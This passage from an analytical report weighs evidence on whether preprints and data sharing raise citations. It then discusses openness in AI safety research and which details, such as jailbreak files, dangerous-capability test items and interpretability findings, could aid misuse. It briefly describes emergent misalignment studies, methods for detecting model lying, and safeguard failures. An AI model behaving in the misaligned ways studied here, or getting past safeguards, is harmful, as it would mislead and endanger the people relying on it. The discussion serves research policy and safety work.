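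The survey also cannot rule out self-selection by authors, which Fraser and colleagues say they did not investigate. They contacted only people who had posted at least one preprint. A laboratory that posts everything it writes is not selecting among its own papers, but it might still attract more citations than a laboratory that posts nothing.

### Randomised trials of free access

The history of open access, which makes journal articles free to read, is a reason to be careful with this kind of evidence. Eysenbach studied 1,492 articles published in 2004 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), whose authors could pay to make an article free immediately. After 10 to 16 months, the 212 free articles averaged 6.4 citations and the others 4.5. Eysenbach controlled for the authors' previous publications and citations, their country, the subject and the type of funding, among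 other things, and the odds of being cited at least once were still 2.9 times as high for the free articles. He also surveyed the authors and found no significant difference between the two groups in how they rated the quality and importance of their papers.

This was much the same case researchers now make for preprints, based on a large citation gap that survives many controls and a survey in which authors don't admit to selection. Two years after the earlier case was made, a randomised trial found no effect of openness on citations.

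For *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations* (2008), Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues got permission from the American Physiological Society to control access to articles on its journals' websites. They randomly chose 247 of 1,619 articles from 11 journals to be free from the day of publication. The other 1,372 were open only to subscribers for the first year. Because the choice was random, the free articles should have been no better on average than the rest, and their authors no more famous.

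Over six months, the free articles had 89% more full-text downloads, even after the researchers excluded known automated programs. They also had 42% more PDF downloads and 23% more unique visitors. But 9 to 12 months after publication, 59% of the free articles had been cited, compared with 63% of the others. The estimated effect of free access was 5% fewer citations, with a confidence interval from 19% fewer to 10% more. A 20% increase in the first year is well outside that range.

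Davis and colleagues suggest that the extra readers did not lead to extra citations because most people who write physiology papers work at institutions that already subscribe to physiology journals. Free access brought in other readers, who had less occasion to cite anything. Researchers also get papers from colleagues, and sometimes cite a paper after reading only its abstract, which was free in both groups.

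A year is a short time to collect citations, so *Open access, readership, citations* (Davis, 2011) extended the experiment to 36 journals in the sciences, social sciences and humanities and followed the articles for three years. *A randomized controlled trial of scientific journal publishing* (2011), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, reports that free access almost doubled downloads in the first year, but the free articles received no more citations within three years.

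These trials are the best evidence that self-selection can create a convincing citation advantage, and they make it doubtful that preprints gain citations simply by being free. They do not rule out other effects of preprints, because they changed who could read a finished article without changing when it appeared. A preprint also makes a paper available months earlier, which would benefit even specialists who already have subscriptions.

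### Trials of publicity

A preprint also gives people two chances to notice a paper, first on the server and again in the journal. Several experiments have tested whether attention alone increases citations.

In *If I tweet will you cite later?*, Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues (2020) report the longer follow-up of a trial at the *International Journal of Public Health*. They randomly chose 65 of 130 articles to promote with a blog post and messages on Twitter and Facebook, repeated at three different times. After at least two years, the promoted articles had 267 citations and the others had 237, a difference of about 13%. Adjusting for how long each article had been out raised the difference to 16%, with a confidence interval from 12% fewer citations to 54% more. Downloads barely differed between the two groups.

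The trial had so few articles that it could easily have missed an effect of 20%. But even downloads rose by only an estimated 4%, which suggests that a journal's social media posts reach few new readers. Tonia and colleagues give the example of their own paper on the trial's first results, which had six citations after two years, although posts about it could have reached more than a million Twitter followers.

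The trial is also relevant to self-promotion, a rival explanation for the extra citations. If tweeting about a paper has little effect on its citations, then the fact that authors who post preprints also tweet more explains little of their advantage. Talks and personal emails might still increase citations, and a message from a well-known scientist may work better than one from a journal's account.

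A much larger trial had a different result. *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform* covered 3,200 articles from 64 journals in eight subject areas, including medicine, the life sciences and computer science. Articles promoted for six months had a citation advantage at the 36-month follow-up. Publicity can therefore increase citations, at least when a platform promotes articles across many publishers' sites.

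Peer review provides similar evidence. A scientist invited to review a manuscript learns of work that she might not otherwise have noticed. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) examined whether invited scientists who had seen the invitation's details later cited the manuscript's corresponding author more often than those who had not. A direct comparison could mislead, because people who open such emails may already be more interested in the author. The researchers therefore used the fact that some invitations go out at weekends, when people treat their email differently. The day of the week should be unrelated to the manuscript's quality.

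They estimated that seeing an invitation led to 0.029 more citations to the author per year, or about one extra citation a year for every 35 people who saw one. A more conservative method gave a smaller effect. Journal editors choose reviewers for their expertise, so an ordinary visitor to a preprint server would probably be less likely to cite the work. Still, the result shows that merely learning about research can lead people to cite its author.

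Both publicity trials promoted articles that journals had already published, so the promotion did not make them available any sooner. Posting a preprint may also attract much less attention than a recommendation platform or a personal invitation. The experiments make it plausible that posting increases citations, but we cannot use them to estimate how large the increase is.

### When journals require data

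Researchers have looked for cases in which authors did not freely choose whether to share their data. *A study of the impact of data sharing on article citations* (Christensen, Dafoe and colleagues, 2019) used journals that began to require data sharing. Articles published just before and just after such a change should be similar in other ways, so the change works somewhat like an experiment.

The study matched 17 leading journals that had introduced a requirement with 13 similar journals that had not. In the five years after publication, articles from after the change received about as many citations as articles from before it. The estimate was about 3% fewer, with a confidence interval from roughly 12% fewer to 7% more.

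This does not mean that sharing data has no effect, because many authors ignored the requirement. Under the new policies, the share of articles with available data ranged from 0% to 83% across journals and averaged 35%. Suppose that all of those authors shared only because of the policy, and that sharing increases citations by 9%, as Piwowar and Vision estimated for gene-activity data. The average article's citations would then rise by only

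0.35 × 9% ≈ 3%,

which is well within the confidence interval.

Christensen and colleagues then looked more closely at two journals that enforced their rules fairly well, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Journal of Political Science*. The share of articles with posted data there jumped from less than a quarter to about 70%. They used the policy as an instrumental variable, something that changes whether authors share their data but has no other connection with citations. (The weekend emails play the same part in the study of review invitations.)

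As a hypothetical example, suppose that a policy raises the share of articles with data from 20% to 70%, and that average citations rise by 10 compared with a similar journal that has no policy. The policy led to data sharing for only half of the articles, so sharing must have added 10/0.5 = 20 citations to each of those, on average. This method avoids the usual self-selection because it doesn't compare authors who volunteered their data with authors who refused.

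Christensen and colleagues did the equivalent calculation with two linked regressions and estimated that sharing data added 97 citations to an article. The standard error was 34, so the confidence interval is about 30 to 164. The average article in the sample had about 99 citations, so sharing data would nearly double the total.

The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first, relevance, is that the policy changed how many authors shared their data, which it clearly did. The second, the exclusion restriction, is that the policy affected citations only through data sharing. Nobody can test this fully, but one can check whether the journals changed in other ways at the same time. Around the time of its new policy, the *American Economic Review* published more experiments, and the share of its articles from the most prestigious institutions rose by as much as 24 percentage points relative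 to a comparable journal. Either change could have raised citations even without data sharing. Christensen and colleagues found no such shift at the political science journal.

The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. For the economics articles alone, the same method gives 673 extra citations per article, in a sample where the average was 123. Leaving out conference papers and similar special issues reduces this to 235. Because the estimate changes so much with the choice of sample, it is not a reliable measure of how large the advantage is. The advantage also appears only in longer-run totals, not in the articles' first five years, although Christensen and colleagues reasonably reply that economics and political science papers get most of their citations after that.

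A data policy differs from preprinting more than any of the other treatments do, because it doesn't change when the paper appears and it gives readers data to use. Economists may also reuse data differently from biologists. The study is some evidence that sharing data can cause extra citations, but the figure of 97 and the near doubling can't be assumed to hold in biomedicine.

### The wider literature

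For *The academic impact of Open Science*, Klebel and colleagues searched for all the evidence on how open science affects research, and included 485 studies. Citations were the most commonly studied outcome, and open access was the most commonly studied practice. They found that preprints were consistently associated with more citations, but no study claimed to have shown a direct causal effect.

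Even the large literature on open access has not settled the question. Klebel and colleagues cite a systematic review of 134 studies by Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman, in which 48% of the studies found a citation advantage, 28% found none, and 24% found one only in some of their data. These percentages mean little if most of the studies have the same flaw, and the reviewers judged that only three of the 134 had a low risk of bias. Of those three, one found a general advantage, one found it only in parts of its data, and one found none.

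Studies with better methods tend to find a smaller citation advantage. Klebel and colleagues mention Staudt's study, which was designed to estimate the causal effect of open access and put it at 3%. However, Gargouri and colleagues compared articles whose authors chose open access with articles whose authors were required to provide it, and found that the advantage did not depend on self-selection. That conflicts with the randomised trials, which have a stronger design but covered only particular journals and at most three years.

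Studies of data policies are no more consistent. Two teams used very similar methods to examine the same journal's switch to required data sharing. One concluded that the policy increased citations by one to four times, the other by 1.5 to two times. Klebel and colleagues call an increase of four times "extremely large" and contrast it with Piwowar and Vision's estimate of 9%.

Sharing data may also reduce a paper's citations in the long run. According to Klebel and colleagues, Kwon and Motohashi found that papers with shared data gain citations at first because other researchers credit them. Later they lose citations because competitors have used the data to write their own papers, which people cite instead. Zhang and Ma found the same reversal in a separate study. By contrast, Piwowar and Vision found that the advantage in their sample was largest for the older papers.

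If the reversal is real, it is bad for the authors but not necessarily for anyone else, because the competitors' papers exist thanks to the shared data. A study that counted only citations to the original paper would record a loss just when other scientists were using the work most.

### How much of the advantage openness causes

The first step of the argument for publishing depends on *p*, the share of the measured advantage that openness causes. For shared data, *p* is probably well above zero. In Piwowar and Vision's sample of citations to papers with shared data, 6% came from people who had reused the data. If none of those citations would have existed without sharing, every 100 citations would have been 94, so reuse alone produced an advantage of about 6.4%. The whole advantage in that study was 9%, so *p* would be around 0.7. This estimate is rough because only about eight of the 138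 citations in the sample came from reuse, and some of the people who reused the data might have cited the paper anyway.

No one has a comparable figure for preprints. The effect could be zero, if authors' reputations and choice of subjects produce the whole gap, or it could be most of the 20%, since no trial has tested the head start that a preprint gives. A modest effect seems most likely. Earlier availability and extra attention should help, but free access by itself appears to do little, and the advantage in *PNAS* had looked just as solid before the trials. If posting a preprint had only the 3% effect that Staudt estimated for open access, *p* would be 0.03/0.20 = 0.15. Setting *p* at 0.5 would be a generous guess. No evidence supports setting it at 1, as people do when they tell authors that a preprint will bring them 20% more citations.

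## Would AI safety research gain as much from openness?

A safety researcher who already publishes at machine learning conferences would probably gain few citations by posting a preprint, because most of her competitors post theirs too. Publishing a result that would otherwise stay in a company memo could gain far more citations. Openness also has benefits that citation counts mostly don't measure, such as letting outsiders find a mistake before a developer relies on the result.

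### Preprints are normal in machine learning

Only about one in eight biologists posts preprints, but most machine learning authors do. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that in each year from 2022 to 2024, 79% to 84% of the papers at three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, had a version on arXiv. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that in a sample of papers submitted to ICML in 2023, more than a quarter were on arXiv before the submission deadline and more than half were there before the authors saw their reviews.

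Sharing code is less common but hardly rare. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether outsiders can verify machine learning results, found public code for about half of the papers at the same conferences in 2024. (Another count put the share at 20%, but it looked for code only in the abstracts.)

Academics who work on AI safety usually make their papers openly available as a matter of custom, while biologists still have to decide whether to do so. The harder decisions in AI safety concern work that would otherwise appear only on a forum or a company's website, or would stay unpublished inside the company.

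The French study has separate estimates for computer science. Journal articles with a preprint had 22% more citations, close to the 19% for all fields. Articles with shared data had 6.5% more and articles with shared software 5.3% more, less than half of the overall figures. These estimates are less precise than the overall ones because only about 38,000 of the study's 576,537 publications were in computer and information sciences, and Colavizza and colleagues used only the journal articles among them. They therefore left out conference papers, which matter most in machine learning.

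The 22% is less impressive than it looks. The regression has a separate term for open access, and in computer science that term was negative. Articles that were free to read had 17.8% fewer citations than paywalled ones, with everything else in the model held fixed. A copy on arXiv normally makes an article count as open access, so both terms apply to an article that is free only because of its preprint:

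1.22 × (1 − 0.178) = 1.00.

The model therefore predicts no more citations for such an article than for a paywalled one without a preprint. In medical research, where the open access term was positive, the same calculation gives 1.177 × 1.135 = 1.34, or 34% more citations. The 22% applies only in comparisons with articles that are free to read in some other way.

### Early and late posting in computer science

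Even when most papers end up on arXiv, authors can choose when to post them. In *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018) studied 4,392 papers from 16 leading computer science conferences between 2007 and 2016, all of which were eventually posted to arXiv. They counted a paper as early if its authors posted it no later than 28 days after the conference's submission deadline, when they would not yet have known whether it was accepted.

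Early papers had 65% more citations in the calendar year after the conference, with a confidence interval of 41% to 94%. The advantage extended to more substantial citations. Early papers had 75% more "influential citations", which exclude self-citations and require some sign that the later paper used the earlier one, such as three or more mentions in the text.

The regression controlled for the conference, the highest h-index among the authors, and how long the paper had been on arXiv before the counting year began. The last control made little difference, but that doesn't rule out a simple head start, because a paper posted early has nearly always been on arXiv longer, and a regression cannot easily separate two variables that move together. Reputation could also explain a good deal. Papers whose best-known author was in the top tenth by h-index had almost three times as many citations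 as those in the bottom tenth. When a confounder is that strong, even small errors in measuring it matter. Feldman and colleagues had no measure of the papers' quality, and they say that their result is not causal.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether posting a paper early helps it get into ICLR. They matched each of 1,486 papers that were on arXiv before the review deadline with a similar submission that was not. The matching used 18 features, including topic, length, and the authors' citation records and institutions. Over three years, the early papers still received about 2.13 times as many citations as their matches. The researchers counted citations from the day each paper first became public, so the early papers did not benefit from having been available longer.

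Elazar and colleagues assumed that early posting has no appreciable effect on citations over a fixed period, so they concluded that the early papers must have been better in ways the matching had missed. They then used the citation gap to correct their estimate of the effect on acceptance. Before the correction, early posting appeared to raise a paper's chance of acceptance by about 10 percentage points. Afterward, the estimated effect was under 4 points in seven of nine versions of the analysis.

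The assumption may be wrong. If two groups have the same idea, later authors may credit the one that posts it first, which computer scientists call flag-planting. Some of the gap could also come from conference acceptance, since the early papers were accepted more often and conferences bring readers. The study cannot show how much of the 2.13 figure is due to early posting and how much to selection. But a preprint is unlikely to double a paper's citations when most rival papers appear on the same server within months. Since a gap that large remained after matching on 18 features, selection could also explain some of the smaller gaps in biomedicine.

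A rough calculation gives the size of the likely gain. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis from the Emerging Technology Observatory with data to the end of 2023, the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. (This is a difference between subjects, and it has nothing to do with openness.) If a preprint caused half of a 22% advantage, which would be generous, an average safety paper would gain

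28 × 0.22 × 0.5 ≈ 3 citations.

### A citation advantage is relative

Even if openness brings one author three extra citations, the field may gain nothing, because those citations might otherwise have gone to other papers.

Suppose that 100 papers compete for 1,000 citations, and that a posted paper always gets 20% more than an unposted one.

| Papers posted | Citations per posted paper | Citations per unposted paper |
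|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| 80 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | (none left) |

However many others already post, an author gets more citations by posting, and a researcher who compared posted papers with the rest would find a 20% advantage. Early adopters get well over the average of ten citations, while authors who post in a field where 80% do so get barely more than the average and mainly avoid falling behind. But the total number of citations stays the same throughout, so once everyone posts, papers average ten citations, as they would if nobody did.

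Ian Rowlands made this point about open access in 2005. He argued that the millionth author to publish openly would have almost no advantage over anyone else, and that total citations could rise only if databases covered more sources or authors wrote longer reference lists. Harnad, a leading advocate of open access, replied in *OA advantage = EA + (AA) + (QB) + QA + (CA) + UA* (2005). He agreed that this competitive part of the advantage would disappear, but expected other parts to last. Researchers would still get results sooner, and they could choose what to cite on merit instead of on which journals their library could afford. In astrophysics, he noted, nearly everything was already free to read, and reference lists had not grown longer, but people used the articles three times as much.

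More recent evidence loosely fits the idea of a shrinking advantage. Mike Taylor compared open and closed articles among 33.3 million published from 2011 to 2021. According to his abstract, reproduced in Price (2026) in *Journal Article*, the citation advantage tends to be lower for recent papers, which were published when open access was more common. Recent papers have also had less time to collect citations, so competition may not be the reason. For citations in policy documents, by contrast, the advantage was larger for recent research. That could matter for work on AI governance, whose intended readers include officials who never write academic papers.

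Sharing data or code can still distinguish a paper when preprints are universal. Astrophysicists have routinely posted to arXiv for decades. Joshi and Croft (2026), in *Open Science in Astrophysics*, studied 53,194 papers from 2021 to 2025 and found that those with open data had 32% more citations and those with open code had 16% more, after controlling for the number of authors, grants and other factors. Only 2.1% of the papers linked to data on Zenodo, the one archive the study checked, and 0.6% linked to code on GitHub. In machine learning, about half of papers come with code, so releasing it distinguishes a paper much less. This may be partly why the French estimate for software in computer science is only 5.3%.

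Tens of thousands of new papers appear on arXiv every month, so the attention a paper gets may depend less on being posted there than on who recommends it. Another paper titled *Position* (2024) found that papers shared by two popular social media accounts were cited more than similar papers. This may simply be because the people behind the accounts are good at spotting important work.

Shifting citations from some papers to others can still help the field, even if the total stays the same. A sound method for monitoring AI systems may draw attention from a weaker one, or machine learning researchers who had ignored safety may start to work on it. A count of extra citations does not distinguish these cases from one in which a safety paper gains citations at the expense of an equally good one.

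### From forum posts to papers

Much AI safety work first appears on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum. In 2022 some contributors argued that the best of it should also go on arXiv. They expected that more machine learning researchers would read it there, build on it and point out its mistakes, and that early citations would attract more readers. They thought submitting a post that already looked like a paper might take less than an hour.

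Others had found it much harder to get their work onto arXiv. Its moderators rejected one well-regarded post about how neural networks learn, giving "blog post" as the reason, and rejected it again after its author reformatted it as a paper. One researcher suggested that work that took less than about 300 hours probably shouldn't be posted there.

One author spent perhaps 20 hours writing a post on why people study the theoretical foundations of AI agents, then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. A co-author spent another 20 to 60 hours, bringing the total for the conversion closer to 150. The co-author said much of the time went into additional writing, diagrams and references, which he thought were improvements, but he saw no such value in adopting a scholarly style or adjusting the margins.

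The same co-author had put two other forum projects on arXiv, and the three papers' citation counts varied widely. One, on the ways a measure fails once people aim at it, took about 100 hours of extra work and later had 57 citations. The other two had no citations on Google after about a year.

A broader objection was that writing papers takes time away from research. Specialists can discuss an idea in a forum's comments within days, and anyone can read the discussion, whereas peer review is slow and private. One researcher who studies the brain for its lessons about AI said he had reached more neuroscientists through posts and direct conversations than he could have through journals. Advocates of publishing papers replied that few researchers put so much effort into contacting strangers. They also complained that forum authors repeat work they have not read, and that busy machine learning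 researchers have little reason to decipher informal posts by people they have never heard of.

The potential audience outside the forums has grown a great deal since then. In one count, which used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the share about AI safety rose from 1% in 2022 to 8.3% in 2026. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available full text had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the people now writing such papers may never look at the Alignment Forum.

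arXiv has also become stricter. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) links new restrictions on position papers in machine learning to worries about declining quality, and cites a change that arXiv made in October 2025. Its computer science section now expects review articles and position papers to have passed peer review before it will accept them. Authors of conceptual essays can therefore no longer count on arXiv as a way to avoid review.

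The argument for posting to arXiv is now strongest for technical results that ordinary machine learning researchers could test or use. For a conceptual essay, 100 hours of rewriting followed by peer review is a lot of work, and a clear summary with a stable link may do nearly as well.

Work that has never left a company needs a different calculation. In the formula from the start of this subject,

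*C* × *A* × *p* × *t* × *w* > *R*,

*C* is the number of citations that a paper would receive without openness. An internal memo receives none from the outside world, so *C* is zero and the left side is zero too, whatever the citation advantage. That is clearly the wrong answer, because publishing the memo would create all of its citations. If it would gather *N* of them, the comparison should be

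*N* × *w* > *R*.

A percentage from biomedical research doesn't help estimate *N*. The best guide is how many citations similar public papers have received. Because outsiders had no access to the material before, both the benefit and the risk of publishing it could be many times larger than those of adding a preprint to a conference paper.

### Do citations measure use?

The third step in the argument assumes that papers with more citations also get more use. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared citations with code quality for 31 test sets that measure the safety of large language models, such as how often a model invents facts or whether it keeps to its safeguards under pressure. The researchers spent more than 220 hours running the code.

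Citations followed the authors' reputations closely. Chu and colleagues ranked the test sets by citations per day and by the highest h-index among the authors, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. They found no significant correlation between citations and code quality, as measured by standard automated checks. Papers with working code had more citations than papers with no accessible code, but only about seven papers had no accessible code.

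GitHub users star projects, usually to bookmark them or show approval. Stars per day and citations per day were only moderately correlated (0.47). The test sets had more stars than other papers on the same topics but not significantly more citations, so citation counts alone would have missed the extra interest from programmers.

Stars do not measure use directly either. Chu and colleagues note that there is no central record of which tests people run. Even when researchers report results from a published test, they may not have run quite the same version as everyone else. Only 39% of the test sets came with code that worked as supplied, and about another 29% worked after repairs. Two teams that repair the same code differently can get different results while citing the same paper.

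Independent checking is another kind of uptake, and it seems to be uncommon. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 27.8%. Navaie also classified the papers alone, so nobody has tested whether a second reader would agree.

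The measure also misses replications done after a paper is published, because the paper could not have cited them. Navaie's result therefore suggests only that authors rarely get an independent check before they publish.

### Results that others checked, corrected or adopted

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is one example of what openness can make possible. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, and they released their data and code. Within four months, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reported the same effect in much smaller models that anyone can download. By then, a group at OpenAI had also reproduced the effect, found patterns inside the model that went with the bad behaviour, and largely reversed that behaviour with a little more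 training.

In another case, outsiders found a problem with a published method. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to tell from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. A reliable method would help detect when a model is lying. A year later, *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, showed that such methods tend to pick up whatever feature of the text is most prominent, which may have nothing to do with truth. The second paper adds one citation to the first, but its main value was to warn anyone who planned to rely on the method.

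The best-known case of adoption is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Safety was one of their main motives. OpenAI later used the approach to train ChatGPT, and Anthropic and Google used it for their assistants.

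The method spread through people as well as publication. Dario Amodei, one of the paper's authors, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and he would have taken his knowledge with him whether or not the paper was public. Companies also had a commercial reason to adopt the method, because it made their products far more useful. A safety technique that only made a model slower or more expensive might have spread much less, however openly its inventors described it.

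These cases are famous because they led to a correction or a change in a product, so they do not show how often open safety research has that effect.

### The case for openness without citations

The first benefit of openness is that outsiders can check the work. Navaie argues that this matters more in alignment than in most of machine learning, because of what the researchers are trying to show. An ordinary paper might claim that a model can do something, and a demonstration is good evidence of that, but a safety paper often claims that a model will not do something, even when someone tries to make it. The team that built a safeguard can test it only against the failures it has thought of, and outsiders will think of others.

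Secrecy also makes it harder to notice when research is going badly. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, an essay on government and military secrecy, describes how an organisation can build a reputation on early successes and then hide its decline. It may keep its funding and public support long after secrecy has begun to hurt its work. A company whose safety team reports only to its own managers could have the same problem, and those managers might not notice.

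The second benefit is that safety methods can spread to rival developers. One company's use of a method does not prevent others from using it, so the benefit grows with each developer that adopts it. If any of several companies could build a dangerous system, a method that only one of them knows offers limited protection.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about safety measures and goals from openness about source code, scientific advances and capabilities. Sharing capabilities could narrow the gap between rivals racing to build very powerful AI. A company with a small lead might then feel unable to use any safety method that caused a delay or limited performance. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures was plausibly good for both present and future generations, and he favoured a partial openness that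 would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and monitor its plans.

This is a reason to treat safety research differently from other AI research, but doing so requires telling the two apart. Reinforcement learning from human feedback belongs in both categories. It gave developers some control over how their models behave and also helped turn those models into products that set off intense competition. Bostrom's argument is strongest for results with little commercial value, such as a test for deceptive behaviour or evidence that a popular safeguard fails.

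Companies may lose less by publishing than they fear. Bostrom points out that copying an idea takes time and effort, so the inventor keeps a lead for a while even after publishing it. Many of the best AI researchers also want to publish, because papers show future employers what they can do. A company that forbids publishing may have more trouble hiring them.

The third benefit is training. A student with a public paper, working code and a model she can download can reproduce a result at home and try to improve on it. If the work is private, she first has to persuade someone at the company to talk to her, or get a job there. A few people in the forum debate suspected that some researchers avoid academic publishing partly to protect themselves from competition. Others found this far-fetched, since anyone can read a forum post, but the worry makes more sense for research that a company never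 releases.

Poor materials reduce this benefit, because code that does not work helps a newcomer little more than no code at all. Even the test programs that Chu and colleagues managed to run took specialists with powerful hardware about two hours on average to set up and complete.

### What private sharing between companies could supply

Companies can get some of these benefits by sharing safety results only with each other. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on AI safety. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models.

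Private sharing could help most with spreading safety methods. If a handful of companies build nearly all of the most capable systems, a message to their safety teams could, within a day, give the people who most need a new method more detail than any company would put in a public paper. It would still miss smaller developers, companies in countries outside the arrangement, and people who modify downloaded models. Each company also decides what to share and has a reason to withhold a safety method that makes its product better than its rivals'.

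Sharing safety research privately with another AI company can partly replace publishing it as a way to have it checked. Another company has the skill and computing power to test a safety claim properly, which many academics lack, and it may be motivated to find a competitor's mistakes. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for signs of misalignment, but they then published their findings. If they had kept the results private, governments and the public would have had to trust two companies that both benefit when people believe AI is safe.

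Private sharing does almost nothing for newcomers, because they don't yet work at the companies. Gated access to a company's unpublished work could help some of them. For an independent researcher or a student with no connections, a public paper may be the only way to learn about the work.

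## Which details of AI safety research could help someone do harm?

Most AI safety papers contain little that an attacker could use. The risk comes mainly from specific materials, such as the questions in a test of weapons knowledge or code that automatically defeats a safeguard, and researchers can often publish a finding without them. Leaving out the dangerous part is harder for studies of what happens inside a model and for methods that also make models more capable, because the finding itself may be most of what someone needs to do harm.

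### Findings and operational detail

| Type of output | Finding | Operational detail |
|---|---|---|
| Test of dangerous biological or cyber knowledge | How a model scores, compared with experts | Questions, answers and any procedures they describe |
| Report of a weakness in a safeguard | What kind of safeguard fails, and how often | Inputs that work, and code that produces more of them |
| Study of model internals | How a model represents some behaviour | Measurements and code for changing that behaviour |
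| Method that also makes models more capable | That the method works, and how well | Training procedure and code |
| Test set for other behaviour | How models score | Questions and answers |

Sometimes the finding itself is more dangerous than the details of the method. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, summarised the main writing on information hazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. One argument it collected is that thinking of a way to misuse something can be harder than doing it, in which case the general idea is the most dangerous part. Another is that experts should not assume other people know what they know. Anyone could have poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol long before it happened, but cases multiplied once the idea was in the news.

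### Tests of dangerous knowledge

A developer testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon needs relevant questions and a set of correct answers to grade the model's responses. A complete test can therefore also serve as a small reference work that experts have already checked.

The most informative experiments are also the hardest to publish. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people perform a task with an AI system and without it, for example with only an internet connection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that running or publishing such a study on weapons development could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria. They can then describe the whole procedure, but readers have to guess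 how well the result applies to weapons development. The report says the resulting lack of evidence adds to already substantial uncertainty about these risks.

Methods for drawing out a model's capabilities may also be hazardous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that a company or country might want to warn others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, so that they could help reduce it. But it adds that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive. A published score does not usually reveal the questions or the method.

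Cybersecurity tests can be less hazardous than biological ones because their designers can plant flaws in software written for the test, so the solutions do not give access to anyone's real computer. However, an automated attacker built to take the test could be used against other targets.

Withholding the contents of a test prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions were good. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting only sensitive information that is not core to the results. Navaie adds that an exception for hazardous information can become a cover for selective secrecy if nobody has to justify using it.

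### Weaknesses in safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something that its safeguards should prevent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a plan for testing how well models resist jailbreaks, distinguishes releases that only document a weakness from those that materially reduce the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to exploit it. Reporting that a safeguard failed in 30% of attempts only documents the weakness, while publishing a file of the successful attempts makes it materially easier to exploit.

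Details of an attack are more hazardous if the attack works on many systems, or if nobody can repair the systems it works on. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, but it can't change copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded.

Many details are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous to publish. A paper may describe a category of attack without giving an example, but a skilled reader may be able to reconstruct one. The more precisely a paper explains why a safeguard failed, the more it helps people repair the safeguard, but also the more it helps anyone who wants to reproduce the failure.

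### Findings about model internals

Interpretability researchers study the patterns of activity inside a model and try to work out what they do. If researchers find the patterns that occur when a model refuses a dangerous request, they may be able to strengthen those patterns, but someone else may be able to use the same finding to weaken them.

Knowing which part of a model controls a behaviour gives an outsider little direct help if the public can reach the model only through a company's website, because changing a model's internals requires its weights. If the model can be downloaded, that knowledge may be all the outsider lacks. The finding is also harder than usual to separate from the operational detail, because a paper that establishes which part controls a behaviour has to show what happens when the researchers alter that part.

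People who control a model from the start could also misuse safety research. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the methods that train models to avoid harmful answers work just as well for censorship, and that some developers and governments already use them that way. A government that can train its own large model has plenty of skilled engineers, so withholding a paper's code would hardly slow it down. The paper proposes remedies other than secrecy, including better audits and competition between models with different values.

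### Methods that make models more capable

Someone can also increase the risk from AI without meaning any harm. A developer might use a safety paper to build a more powerful model, leaving less time to solve the remaining safety problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, asked whether work on model internals has the same effect. They found that it had led to very few gains in capability, and noted that most advances had come from broad insights combined with trial and error. But they thought this record might only reflect how little the field understood so far. A method that explained how models work would probably be more useful for both safety and capability.

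Researchers who were asked for their views gave conflicting answers. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community whose members share results only with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda thought that tracking indirect effects was too hard and would paralyse people. He preferred to ask whether a result would directly help someone trying to build more capable models, and said that most research that would cause harm if published is probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper observed that techniques for making models easier to interpret usually make them perform worse, which is a reason to worry less about those techniques.

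Hobbhahn and Chan recommend sending work with a high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. They also warn that a few publication decisions will account for most of the effect, so a researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm has learned little about what would happen if she published a major one.

Withholding the code helps less with this type of output than with the others, because an AI company that learns that a method works can usually afford to rebuild it.

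### Test sets and training data

Publishing a test set can do damage even if it doesn't help anyone carry out an attack. Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the web. If that text includes the test set, a model can memorize the answers, and its score no longer shows what it can do.

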